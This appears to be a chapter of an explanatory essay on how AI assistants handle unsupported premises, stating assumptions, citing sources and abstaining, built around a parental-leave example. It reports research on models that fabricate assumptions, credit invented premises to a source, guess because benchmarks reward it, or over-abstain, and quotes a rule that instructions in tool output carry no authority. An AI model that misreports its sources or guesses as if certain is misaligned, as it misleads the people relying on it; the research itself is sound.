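A combination of two open models scored 0.816 when a reported assumption only had to belong to the same category as one on the list. When it also had to describe the same decision, the score fell to 0.66. The stricter score is the one that matters to a developer, because under the looser rule "returns an empty list if there is no solution" could count as a match for "returns the first solution without looking for others", since both concern the handling of unusual cases. A program that reads only the comments in the code scored just 0.079 on the stricter measure.

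These scores mostly measure agreement with GPT-4o, which wrote the reference list. Two developers, one of them Wu, checked the part covering 30 of the tasks and found it largely sound. The list contains only five security assumptions, and the models scored about 0.5 on those, although an unstated choice about passwords may be the most harmful kind. The system also sometimes made up the assumptions it extracted. In one case it reported that login tokens expire after an hour when the code contained no expiry rule, which would leave a reader who trusted the label worse off than one who had no label.

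Revising an assumption was less reliable than finding one. Targeted rewrites changed less code than having a model edit the whole program or write it afresh, but only 83.3% of the resulting programs compiled, compared with 100% for the other two methods. Most failures came from decisions that depended on each other. For instance, switching to bcrypt could break an error-handling rule written for the old method. Unlike a truth maintenance system, AssumptionMiner doesn't recheck its other links after a change.

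Code is easier to test, because one can run it and see whether an alternative makes a difference. For an answer about leave, the nearest equivalent is the pair of scenarios that Amazon's solver returns.

### Who should assign the label

A model can't label an assumption it fails to detect, so there is a good case for having something else do the labelling. *INDRA* (Akselrad and Proctor, 2026) describes a tool that lets researchers question a language model about internal documents from tobacco, oil and chemical companies. The model tags sentences that draw on background knowledge, go beyond a literal reading or adopt a viewpoint the user asked for. A separate script, which uses no language model, then checks claims against the documents the user selected and tags any it can't verify as background knowledge.

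Scripts are good at checking quotations because they can compare the words directly. In Akselrad and Proctor's tests, INDRA invented none of its 3,643 quotations and credited about 0.5% of them to the wrong document. Claude Sonnet 5, given the same documents without the safeguards, credited 5% to 9% to the wrong document. A claim in new words is harder to check. The sentence "Dana gets parental leave" isn't in the policy or the staff list. If a personnel file showed that Dana had eighteen months' service, the company's documents would entail the claim without containing the sentence, and a script that only looked for the sentence would still tag it as unsupported.

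A correct source label also doesn't make a claim true. INDRA once generated the claim that Exxon took climate seriously as a physical phenomenon, because the model had treated the company's employee magazines as reliable. Akselrad and Proctor call this the gullibility problem.

In an experiment on news-style reports, Duggal, Ramanna and Vassiliades (2026), in *Concept-Grounded Attention*, compared models that had to work out a claim's status with models that received it ready-made. Under their rule, a claim counted as confirmed only if enough independent sources supported it. Two outlets with the same publisher counted as one source, for the same reason that an accuser who merely repeats another adds nothing to the case against Smith. The models received the rule in their instructions, and the table shows how often they made unsupported assertions in the cases where that was possible:

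| Model | From raw reports | From claims listed with their sources | From claims with a computed status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 32.0% | 67.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.0% | 65.7% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 53.7% | 67.0% | 5.0% |

An unsupported assertion here could be a single-source claim presented as established, a retracted claim used as if it still stood, or an unconfirmed claim preferred to its rival. Listing the sources next to each claim raised the error rate for all three models, which now relied on retracted claims in almost every case that contained one.

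The near-perfect results in the last column should be discounted somewhat, because the experimenters invented the data and sorted the test cases by the same rule that computes the status, so the label was bound to be right. Outside the experiment, a label could be wrong because a registry of publishers is incomplete or two reports share a hidden origin. The experiment does show that a model can repeat a status correctly when it can't reliably work one out. For Dana, a few lines of ordinary code can compare a start date with today's date and return "qualifies", "doesn't qualify" or "no date on file", and the assistant then only has to pass the result on.

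Even a correct label can lead a model to leave out relevant information. GPT-OSS-120B tended to answer "unknown" when a claim was labelled unconfirmed. It should have reported the claim as unconfirmed.

### Labels that say how a source supports a claim

A link to a document leaves the reader to find the relevant sentence and work out what it has to do with the claim. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GenProve*, trained a model to provide both as it writes. After each sentence of an answer, the model lists the source sentences behind it and marks each as a quotation, a compression (a summary of one or more sentences) or an inference. If Dana's start date were on file, the answer could look like this:

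"Dana gets parental leave (policy, sentence 1, inference; personnel file, sentence 3, inference)."

The reader can look up two sentences and repeat the reasoning. If the label cited only the policy, a careful reader might notice that nothing in the policy concerns Dana.

A label counted as correct only if it named the right document, sentence and relation. The trained model, with 8 billion parameters, reached an F1 of 51.2 out of 100. The best of 14 other models, GLM-4.5 with 355 billion parameters, reached 44.6, and GPT-5 reached only 17.9. The comparison favours the trained model, because the others had only a prompt to explain the format. When Wei and colleagues scored only the choice of document, the trained model's F1 rose to 92.4, so it nearly always found the right document, and most of its errors were in the sentence or the relation.

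All the models did best on quotations and much worse on inferences. This is unfortunate because readers can check a quotation by searching for it, but need more help spotting an assumption like Dana's year of service in an inference. The scheme also has no label for a claim without a source. Experts had checked that the cited sentences fully supported every sentence in the training data, so the data contained no examples of claims that should be labelled unsupported.

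*The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (Ozturk and Aydiner, 2026), an open specification for recording what an AI system's answers rest on, does provide for that case. It requires a system that can't measure something to record the gap and the reason for it, rather than fill in a zero or a default score. It also distinguishes whether a cited passage supports a claim from whether the model relied on that passage, since a model can produce a claim from its training and add a supporting citation afterwards. The paper cites a 2025 study in which up to 57% of citations failed to reflect what the model had relied on. A reader who wants to know whether Dana qualifies needs the passage to support the claim, but someone trying to find out why the assistant made a mistake needs to know what it relied on.

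Ozturk and Aydiner's own tests show that such records are difficult to fill in automatically. They tried two automatic methods for telling evidence that does not address a claim from evidence that contradicts it. Both methods had an AUC of 0.008, far below the minimum of 0.65 set in advance. Guessing would score 0.5, so the methods had put the two kinds of case in almost exactly the wrong order. One likely reason is that a contradicting passage shares many words with the claim, as "Dana does not have a year's service" does with "Dana has a year's service", while a passage that does not address the claim shares few. A method that relies on shared words would rate the contradiction as the better support. The test collection was small, with only 22 cases where the evidence did not address the claim.

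Ozturk and Aydiner also found that in 118 of 221 selected cases, the software that assembled the prompt had cut out the text containing the answer before the model saw it. A log of the retrieved documents would still have listed the right source. After repairs, the software kept the text in all 221 cases. Ozturk and Aydiner work for the organisation that develops the system they tested, so the failures they report are more credible than the successes. They have not yet run their planned test of whether human reviewers find the cited evidence adequate.

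### Do readers ignore labels?

A label helps only if readers heed it. People ignore many warnings, but one experiment suggests that they heed some expressions of doubt. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine expressed doubt in the first person, participants trusted it less, agreed with it less often and got more questions right. They seem to have done better because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

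Source labels have a more mixed record. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that breaks an answer about research papers into separate claims and shows which of them the papers support. The 26 researchers who tried it trusted the answers less than they did with an ordinary interface, but they relied on the AI's text just as much when they edited a document. Checking the claims was hard work, and they mostly avoided it.

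The two results may differ because the labels require different amounts of work from the reader. Someone who sees "I'm not sure" next to a medical answer can choose another answer, whereas a researcher who sees a claim labelled unsupported has to go back to the papers. If that is right, the objection holds mainly for labels that create work. "Assuming a year's service" creates very little work for Dana, who knows the start date, but a lot for a manager who would have to request the file.

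A source label should lead to the relevant passage itself, not to an explanation of why the source supports the claim. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared aids for judging whether an AI had extracted information correctly from a document. People who saw the relevant passage judged about as well as people who had the full text, and did so faster. People who saw an explanation written by a language model were also fast, but missed more errors. An explanation can make a wrong answer look more credible, as the students' own explanations did with the invented firefighters.

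### Does labelling everything convey nothing?

Another complaint is that a cautious system will label every sentence, so readers will learn nothing from the labels. The complaint is correct for a bare warning such as "this may be wrong". Like a witness's testimony, such a warning is evidence with a likelihood ratio of a/b, where a is the probability that the system labels an unsupported claim and b the probability that it labels a supported one. With the rates of 80% and 20% assumed earlier for RAGTruth, the ratio is 4, and a label raises the chance that a sentence is unsupported from 13% to 37%, which helps the reader choose which sentences to check. If the system labels everything, the ratio is 1 and a label doesn't change that chance, as with the standing notice under a chatbot's window that it can make mistakes.

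This argument doesn't apply to stated assumptions, because they have content of their own. Even if every answer about leave included one, Dana would still know what to check after reading "assuming a year's service". But Wu's tasks averaged 3.8 assumptions in about eleven lines of code, and an ordinary paragraph of advice could easily contain as many. The answer about Dana also assumes that the policy is current and the staff list is accurate. No reader would want all of these stated every time, so the assistant should choose based on how likely each assumption is to be false and how much would change if it were. Three in ten employees lack a year's service, and without it Dana gets no leave, so the assistant should state that it is assuming a year's service.

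## Questioning unsupported premises and seeking the missing evidence

A manager asks the assistant, "When does Dana's parental leave start?" No date can be correct unless Dana gets parental leave, so the manager is taking that for granted. Linguists call a claim taken for granted in this way a presupposition. One way to recognise a presupposition is to negate the sentence, since the presupposition usually remains. "Dana's leave starts in March" and "Dana's leave doesn't start in March" both presuppose that Dana has leave.

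If the assistant immediately looks for a date, it has accepted a claim that nobody asserted and neither the policy nor the staff list supports. It could instead reply that it has no record of Dana's length of service, then ask for the start date or look it up.

### Why hearers accept what speakers take for granted

People accept presuppositions all the time, and usually they are right to. David Lewis's *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979) compares a conversation to a baseball game. A conversation also has a running score, which includes what everyone currently takes for granted. Unlike baseball players, speakers can often change the score by acting as if it were different. If someone says something that is acceptable only given a certain presupposition, and nobody objects, the presupposition normally becomes part of the score. Lewis called this accommodation.

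Suppose a colleague says "I'm late because my car broke down". You didn't know they had a car, but you take it for granted without asking for proof. If they had blamed a helicopter, you would probably have asked about it. Lewis allowed for such cases by saying that accommodation happens only within certain limits.

Accommodation saves a lot of time, and it works because speakers generally know about their own cars and want to be understood. The manager who asks when Dana's leave starts may have approved it. The question is also some evidence that Dana is getting leave, since managers are more likely to ask it about people who are.

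A web page or the output of another program deserves less trust. The page might be out of date or about another Dana, or someone might have planted it to influence the assistant. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) distinguishes between premises from such sources and premises that a user is entitled to stipulate. A manager can say "Suppose Dana has a year's service" and expect the assistant to reason from that premise. But the premise might be false, so the manager can't use the result to approve Dana's actual request.

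False and unverifiable presuppositions are common in real questions. *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?* (2021) found that about 21% of naturally occurring unanswerable questions contain an unverifiable presupposition. The question in its title contains a false one, that a linguist invented the lightbulb.

### When the unsupported premise is useful

Madiraju tested whether language models treat an unsupported premise differently when they can use it in a calculation. The main experiment took arithmetic word problems from GSM8K, a standard collection, and added one invented premise to each. Some premises supplied a number the model could use, while the others were useless for the calculation.

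One problem involved someone called Jones and 14 items, with no mention of a price. When the question began "Given that Jones was born in Ohio" and asked for the total in dollars, the model replied that nobody could determine the total because the problem contained no financial information. When the question began "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", the same model multiplied 14 by $3 and answered $42, even though the problem didn't support that premise either.

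Each of four models received 150 questions of each kind. A response counted as "flagged" if the model said that the question couldn't be answered from what it had been given, and as "answered" if the model supplied an answer anyway. These are the results when the premise concerned a person named in the problem:

| Model | Flagged: useless premise | Flagged: usable premise | Answered: useless premise | Answered: usable premise |
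|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 85.3% | 55.3% | 36.7% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67.3% | 47.3% | 46.7% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.7% | 74.0% | 18.7% | 40.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 90.7% | 78.7% | 23.3% | 48.7% |

The pattern was the same when the premise was about someone the problem didn't mention. Across both versions, making the premise usable reduced flagging by 8 to 30 percentage points and increased answering by 9 to 37 points.

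With a usable premise, Gemma-4-26B's rates of flagging the question and answering it add up to 127.4%, so at least 27% of its responses did both. A reply such as "The problem gives no price, but at $3 each the total is $42" could fall into this group, and it would be a very good one.

The models may not have done anything wrong by answering. The word problem alone doesn't determine the total, but the total must be $42 if the premise in the question also counts as evidence. Nobody had told the models to reject premises introduced in the question, and Madiraju accepts that computing with them can be legitimate conditional reasoning, as well as cooperative in Lewis's sense. I would go further and say that the contrast between Ohio and the $3 price can't by itself show a fault. A perfect conditional reasoner would show the same contrast, because it would flag every question with a useless premise,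 where the total can't be worked out, and answer every question with a usable one. The contrast does show that these models are much less likely to mention a missing source once they have a number to work with.

Madiraju also used passages of text, including one about the Normans. When asked how many settlements the Normans controlled, a model answers that the passage doesn't give the number. But when told that they controlled 12 settlements of 400 inhabitants each and asked for the total population, it answers 4,800. Models sometimes introduced a calculation like this by attributing the invented premise to the passage. This is harder to excuse than the earlier results, because conditional reasoning doesn't require the false attribution, and a reader who trusted it would think the number had a source.

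On these passages, Gemma-4-E2B flagged 94.7% of the questions that asked for a missing fact, but only 52.7% of those that asserted it. The two Qwen models tested flagged at least 94% of both kinds, so only one model showed this large gap. On the word problems, all three smaller models flagged a missing fact less often when it was asserted than when it was asked for.

Madiraju also altered Gemma-4-E2B's reasoning partway through, either deleting an intermediate number or replacing it with a wrong one. When the change came late, the model still reached the correct answer 97.9% of the time after a deletion, but only 34.5% of the time after a replacement. It flagged only 34% of the wrong numbers, which is a clearer failure because it could have checked them against the original problem. An assistant might make the same mistake with Dana's records. It will probably detect a blank start date, but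 if the field contains another Dana's date, it may calculate the length of service without checking it.

All four models are small, with 2 to 26 billion parameters, and current systems are far larger. Flagging dropped less in the larger model of each family, by 12 points rather than 30 for Gemma and by 15 rather than 20 for Qwen. Madiraju scored the responses by matching phrases and checked only 40 by hand, so the exact rates are uncertain.

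### Asking a model to check the reasoning

A company could ask a second model to look for missing premises. Madiraju gave the same four models worked solutions that left out a required step or included an invented supporting fact, and asked them whether the answer followed. The models accepted 78% to 99% of the solutions with a missing step. This is partly defensible, because a reader can often supply the step and Madiraju hadn't asked whether the working was complete. But a model that fills in missing steps would probably also accept an argument that goes straight from the policy to Dana's leave.

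Only the largest judge, Gemma-4-26B, was noticeably better at spotting invented facts than missing steps. It rejected 29.3% of the solutions with an invented fact, 4.7% of those with a missing step and 2.0% of those left intact. Madiraju had predicted that judges would be more lenient towards invented facts than towards missing steps, and reports that the prediction failed. The smaller judges' results support few conclusions. Qwen2.5-3B, for instance, answered "valid" for 148 of 150 items.

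Telling a model to decide whether to question a premise can also make its responses worse. Madiraju instructed Gemma-4-E2B to label each question ANSWER, ASK or REJECT before responding. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 0.608 to 0.392, and the share of contradictory questions that it correctly rejected fell from 0.300 to 0.050. This result comes from one prompt on the smallest Gemma model, so it doesn't show that such instructions fail in general. Mohammadi's instruction to stay within the supplied material worked far better. Still, a developer who adds such an instruction should test it on ordinary questions as well as faulty ones.

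### Looking up the missing fact

Often the assistant can look up a missing fact in a database instead of asking someone. Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, tested whether models with such access use it. Each task gave the model a table of five candidates, with one entry marked NOT_SUPPLIED, and rules for deciding who qualified. The instructions said that NOT_SUPPLIED meant unknown, not false, forbade guessing, and explained how to look up the entry with a single request. The model had to name the one candidate who qualified or report that the table didn't establish one.

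An unsupported answer can be right by luck, so Bronder identified unsupported answers without relying on the hidden value. A separate program filled the gap with each permitted value and worked out the correct answer each time. If the answers differ, a model that names a winner without looking up the missing value has made an unsupported claim.

The same procedure works for Dana. The answer depends on Dana's length of service, so the assistant should look that up. If Dana were a contractor, the answer would be "no leave" for either length of service, and the assistant could answer immediately.

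Qwen3-32B, an open model, requested the missing value in 469 of its 512 first responses and named a winner without requesting it in 33. In one case, the model noted in its written reasoning that the missing entry could change the result, then ruled out a candidate because it couldn't confirm that the entry was "yes". This is the closed-world assumption, which the instructions had explicitly forbidden. Chance also played a part, since the 33 claims came from 31 prompts that Qwen had each answered twice, and 29 of those prompts produced the mistake only once.

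Bronder then returned to each of the 33 conversations at the point where the model had made its claim, and continued it in three ways. The continuations differed by a single character in the reply from the database:

| Reply from the database | Claims kept | Claims withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| A value that ruled out the claim | 0 | 33 |
| A value that supported the claim | 33 | 0 |
| No value | 33 | 0 |

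The model responded correctly to evidence every time. When a reply contained no evidence, the model kept its claim, though it should have withdrawn it because the claim was still unsupported. Reminding the model to think again may therefore be a poor substitute for giving it the personnel file.

In a separate experiment with 64 cases that needed a lookup, a program applied the fill-in-the-gap test to every answer and requested the missing value whenever the model had made an unsupported claim. It found 21 such claims, 10 wrong and 11 right by luck. Given the missing values, the model corrected all 10 wrong claims and kept the other 11, which now had support. Correct answers rose from 54 to 64, and supported answers from 43 to 64. A company that investigated only the assistant's wrong answers would have missed 11 of the 21 unsupported claims.

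Another model, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, looked up the value in all 512 of its first responses and never made an unsupported claim. Some models, then, already check reliably when the gap is this obvious. But Bronder's tasks were artificial, and a real leave policy has no field marked NOT_SUPPLIED. For a program to try different values for Dana's service, someone would have to specify that service matters, or the program would need a translated policy like the one in Amazon's system. The experiments also tested only whether a model withdraws a claim that goes too far, and not whether a model that has wrongly answered "not established" changes its answer when the evidence arrives.

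### How a question affects the person who answers it

If Dana's start date isn't on file, the assistant has to ask for it. Asking may also change how carefully the person reads the answer that follows. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Is That Clear?* with 180 people who used an AI assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip. Half received an answer directly, and half first answered two clarifying questions about their preferences.

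Every participant worked through three scenarios, each with a written brief that set out three firm requirements. In two of the scenarios, the assistant's answer broke one of these requirements. In a scenario about buying a smart lock, for example, the brief required installation within a week, and participants were asked a clarifying question about whether they would install the lock themselves or have someone else do it. The faulty answers always respected the preferences participants had expressed, but participants could find the mistakes by comparing the answer with the brief.

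Participants who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time reviewing the answers, wrote fewer follow-up requests and accepted more answers unchanged, including faulty ones. Their general trust in the assistant was no higher. They were more likely to miss a mistake when it concerned a part of the decision that a question had addressed. For example, someone who has just said they want a professional installer may see one in the answer and not check whether the installer is free this week.

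Zheng and colleagues compared answering questions and then getting a tailored answer with getting an answer straight away, so the tailoring could account for some of the effect. An answer that matches your preferences gives you less reason to look for problems. People may also overestimate how much they check. Of the 180 participants, 143 said they always or often compared options and checked details when working with AI.

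The planted mistakes were relatively easy to notice. In a pilot with 21 people, six noticed an answer that broke a requirement, but only one noticed an answer that contradicted its source. An employee is even less likely to notice an invented leave rule. If the assistant asks for Dana's start date and then replies "You have eighteen months' service, so you get parental leave on full pay", Dana may well accept "on full pay" because the rest is right, even though the policy doesn't mention pay.

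This is a reason to ask only when the answer matters, but it doesn't justify guessing, because a guess about Dana's service is wrong three times in ten.

### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose we measure costs in hours of people's time. A wrong answer about Dana's leave costs 10 hours, because Dana and the team will have to change their plans. Withholding an answer costs 4, because Dana has to find someone else who knows, and asking for the start date costs 1. With a probability of 0.7 that Dana has a year's service, the expected losses are

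- answer: 0.3 × 10 = 3
- withhold: 4
- ask: 1.

The assistant should ask. The ranking changes with the cost of asking and with the probability:

| Situation | Answer | Withhold | Ask | Smallest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company-wide figure (0.7), asking costs 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | Ask |
| Company-wide figure (0.7), asking costs 3.5 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | Answer, stating the assumption |
| Call-centre figure (0.45), asking costs 4.5 | 5.5 | 4 | 4.5 | Withhold |

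Asking could cost 3.5 if, say, Dana is travelling and the manager has to finish the team's schedule today. In general, if p is the probability that the answer is right, C the cost of a wrong answer and a the cost of asking, answering beats asking when

(1 − p) × C < a, or equivalently p > 1 − a/C.

If a mistake is 10 times as bad as asking a question, the assistant should skip the question only when its probability of being right is above 0.9. If a mistake is 100 times as bad, that probability must be above 0.99.

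The calculation assumes that asking always produces the right start date. Suppose instead that Dana replies with probability r, and that without a reply the assistant answers anyway, at an expected loss of 3. The expected loss from asking is then 1 + 3(1 − r). This is below 3 when r is above one third, so a question can be worth sending even to someone who often ignores messages.

It also matters who reads the answer. The loss of 3 applies to a flat "Dana gets parental leave", or when the reader is a manager who doesn't know when Dana started. If Dana, who does know, would notice a false "assuming a year's service" four times in five, and noticing it prevented the whole loss, the expected loss from the labelled answer would be 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, which is less than the loss from asking. The labelled answer can therefore be better than a question when Dana is the reader, but the manager still needs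 the start date.

The reduced checking that Zheng and colleagues found also adds to the cost of asking. If one answer in five contains some other mistake costing 10, and having answered a question makes Dana 25 percentage points more likely to miss it, the added cost is 0.2 × 0.25 × 10 = 0.5. This brings the cost of asking to 1.5, which is still lower than that of a flat answer, but several unnecessary questions could eliminate the advantage. These figures are invented, and a company would have to estimate its own. It might also decide that wrongly promising leave is worse than wrongly refusing it, in which case it would need a separate cost for each mistake.

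### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI gives its models instructions on such matters in its Model Spec, a public document that OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The February 2025 version included the rule "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", as the AI commentator thezvi notes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. It was a guideline, the weakest level of rule in the document. A user can override a guideline without mentioning it, for example by making clear that they just want a quick answer.

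OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) instructs the model to consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask where appropriate. Its example is a request to "clean up my desktop", which a model might take as permission to delete all the files. Only the user can say what they meant. An assumption about Dana's length of service is different because it concerns a fact, and the personnel file may be a better source than the person asking.

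That version also gives no authority by default to instructions in quoted text or in the output of tools, the programs that a model can call. If a web page contains the sentence "Approve Dana's leave", the assistant should ignore it unless someone with authority has said otherwise. This rule covers only commands, so it doesn't settle whether the assistant should believe a claim on a web page that Dana joined in 2022. An update on August 18, 2026 was more relevant to that question. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, it clarified how the assistant should handle "false or unsupported premises".

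The current version dates from October 29, 2026. As OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains, it reorganises the rules around five values, and one of them is honesty and transparency. Several of its examples concern assumptions:

- **Comparing job offers.** The model may use priorities that the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, provided that it makes these assumptions visible and lets the user correct them, as Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports.
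- **Ordering pad thai.** The model finds an old order confirmation in which the user mentioned a severe peanut allergy. It should ask whether to add a note before ordering. Ignoring the allergy and adding the note without asking both count as bad responses.
- **Ordering sweets.** A user who has asked for help in resisting impulsive orders, and then requests a chocolate cake, should get a question first. An order of cupcakes for a child's class needs no question, according to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*.
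- **Avoiding an airline fee.** The user wants a $150 fee cancelled by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The model may not invent a death in the family. It has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay.

Like the leave policy, the airline's rule offers a benefit only if a condition is met, and a model that made up a bereavement would be deliberately supplying the missing premise. The job-offer example is the closest to "Dana gets parental leave, assuming a year's service".

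The allergy example shows how little effort a good question can take, but thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers it poorly chosen. Pad thai normally contains crushed peanuts, so someone with a severe allergy would be unlikely to order it from just any restaurant. thezvi's wider complaint is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases. That seems fair. Dana's case at a probability of 0.7 is harder than any of the four, because the right response depends on how much trouble it is to ask and on who is reading.

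In October 2025 OpenAI extended its guidance on self-harm to signs of delusions and mania, deliberately limiting when the model should accept a user's premises. When a user expresses distress or ungrounded beliefs, the model should acknowledge the feelings without reinforcing inaccurate or potentially harmful ideas. Suppose a user asks, "How do I find the microphones my neighbours have hidden in my walls?" Advice on where to look would accept that the microphones exist and might strengthen a delusion. Flatly denying that they exist would also go beyond what the model knows. The model can say that the situation sounds frightening and ask what makes the user think the microphones are there.

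Anthropic trains its Claude models on a written constitution that, as thezvi points out, emphasises character and virtue, while OpenAI's Model Spec consists mainly of rules of action. A developer can write a rule for what the assistant should do when a start date is missing and then test for it. Relying on character means counting on the model to recognise that an honest assistant wouldn't present a guess as if it came from the records. That might work better for gaps nobody thought of, but it is harder to predict whether the model will ask, look something up or state its assumption. The difference is partly one of emphasis, since OpenAI also wants its models to understand intentions instead of following instructions literally, and is exploring training methods to help them internalise the Spec's principles, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

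OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't fully reflect the new Spec. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, measured compliance with an earlier version in March, using 596 short conversations that covered 225 of its clauses. GPT-4o complied in 72% of the conversations, o3 in 80%, GPT-5 Instant in 82% and GPT-5 Thinking in 89%, while the later GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking complied in 84% and 87%. *SpecEval* (2025) tested models against their own developers' published rules and also found significant gaps in compliance.

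The model GPT-5 Thinking rated each response from 1 to 7 five times, and a response counted as compliant if the median rating was 6 or 7. GPT-5 Thinking also got the highest score, so it may have rated its own answers slightly generously. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the scores don't weight the clauses by importance or by how often each situation arises. The conversations were also mostly simple, everyday ones. There were fewer than three per clause on average, so the results are weak evidence of how reliably a model follows any single rule, such as the one about stating assumptions. The results also predate the August update on unsupported premises.

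## Withholding or deleting unsupported claims

If nobody can supply Dana's start date in time and a labelled guess isn't good enough, the assistant can withhold the claim. It can decline the whole question ("I can't tell whether Dana gets parental leave"), or it can delete the unsupported sentence and keep the rest ("Employees with a year's service get parental leave. Dana is an employee."). Deleting requires a decision about every claim in a draft rather than one decision about the whole answer, and researchers have developed different methods for declining and deleting.

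### A rule for declining

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a scoring rule for questions that have a right answer. The model gets 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and loses t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The threshold t is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1, and the prompt states it. If the model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

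p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Multiplying by 1 − t turns this into p − t, so answering beats declining exactly when p is greater than t. For "Dana gets parental leave", with a probability of 0.7, the rule gives these results:

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.7 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.2 | Decline |
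| 0.9 | 9 | −2.0 | Decline |

The preprint gives the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2, but that is a misprint.

A threshold can also be based on actual losses. In the earlier example, a wrong answer about Dana's leave loses 10 hours and withholding loses 4. Answering has the lower expected loss when (1 − p) × 10 is less than 4, which is when p is above 0.6, so t is 0.6.

The rule depends on how probable the answer is, not on whether the evidence supports it. At t = 0.5, the assistant should say that Dana gets leave, although it knows only the company-wide average. In the rare-disease example, the rule would forbid asserting the diagnosis at almost any threshold, although the positive test supports it. A company that wants answers based on its own records therefore needs to check answers against those records as well as set a threshold.

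### Why ordinary tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models don't penalize wrong answers, which is equivalent to setting t at 0. A guess then has an expected score of p, and "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing is better whenever it has some chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. A random date would be right about one time in 365, so on an ordinary test even a random date has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

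Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives some, but under its instructions "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations. Since developers use such scores to choose between versions of a model, they may choose the version that is better at guessing.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, the version published in Nature) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini has the higher accuracy, with 20.6% of questions answered correctly against 16.0% for GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered 76.8% of the questions wrongly and GPT-5-mini 20.8%, because GPT-5-mini declined to answer most of them. With a penalty of one point for each wrong answer, o4-mini would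 score −56.2 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini −4.8.

When instructed never to decline, GPT-5-mini answered 21.8% of questions correctly and 76.7% incorrectly. Without that instruction, it declined more often and gave about 6 fewer right answers and about 56 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions.

### Doubts about this account

Benchmarks can't fully explain these errors. Kalai and colleagues also prove that initial training produces errors even if all the training text is true, because a model can't work out arbitrary facts from a pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this training. The scoring argument is meant to explain why later training doesn't remove these errors. It shows that there is an incentive to guess, but not how much of the guessing the incentive causes.

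Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, considers the objection that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have already made their models better at abstaining through honesty training, without waiting for new benchmarks. Ravikumar replies that this training helps mainly where a model can detect its uncertainty, and conjectures that it won't help where the model is confident but wrong. The distinction is fair, but the conjecture is untested. Ravikumar would stop calling benchmark reform necessary if training alone brought errors below 10% on a suitable test.

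Penalties can also favor a model that never answers. When Ravikumar rescored eight older models on SimpleQA with a penalty of one point, all eight scored below zero, so a program that answered "I don't know" to everything would have beaten them. Kate Soule of IBM points out in IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations* that such a model would not be very useful. Ravikumar suggests publishing scores at a range of thresholds, together with how often each model abstains and for whom. A model may be right to decline more medical questions in Swahili than in English if it is less accurate in Swahili, but Swahili speakers still get fewer answers, and a single score would not show that.

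A score with three outcomes also has no obvious place for a conditional answer such as "Dana gets parental leave, assuming a year's service". OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* recommends partial credit for appropriate expressions of uncertainty, but someone has to decide how much. A single confidence threshold doesn't deal well with faulty questions either. If a manager asks when Dana's leave starts and an old email mentions March, the assistant may be confident of "March" even though Dana has no leave. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) argues that recognising a question nobody should answer requires a signal other than confidence in the answer.

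The most practical doubt is whether models follow a threshold stated in the prompt. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters). At a threshold of t = 0.75, the models declined 20% of the questions on average. An extra line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in the prompt, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made them decline more questions, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points.

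Without the line, models sometimes declined a question at one threshold and then answered it at a higher one, which makes no sense if their beliefs stay the same. One model did this on up to 40% of the questions. Even when Moon told the models how likely a proposed answer was to be correct, the threshold barely affected their decisions. The four larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested declined more questions as the threshold rose, but not enough. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four would have scored higher by declining every question.

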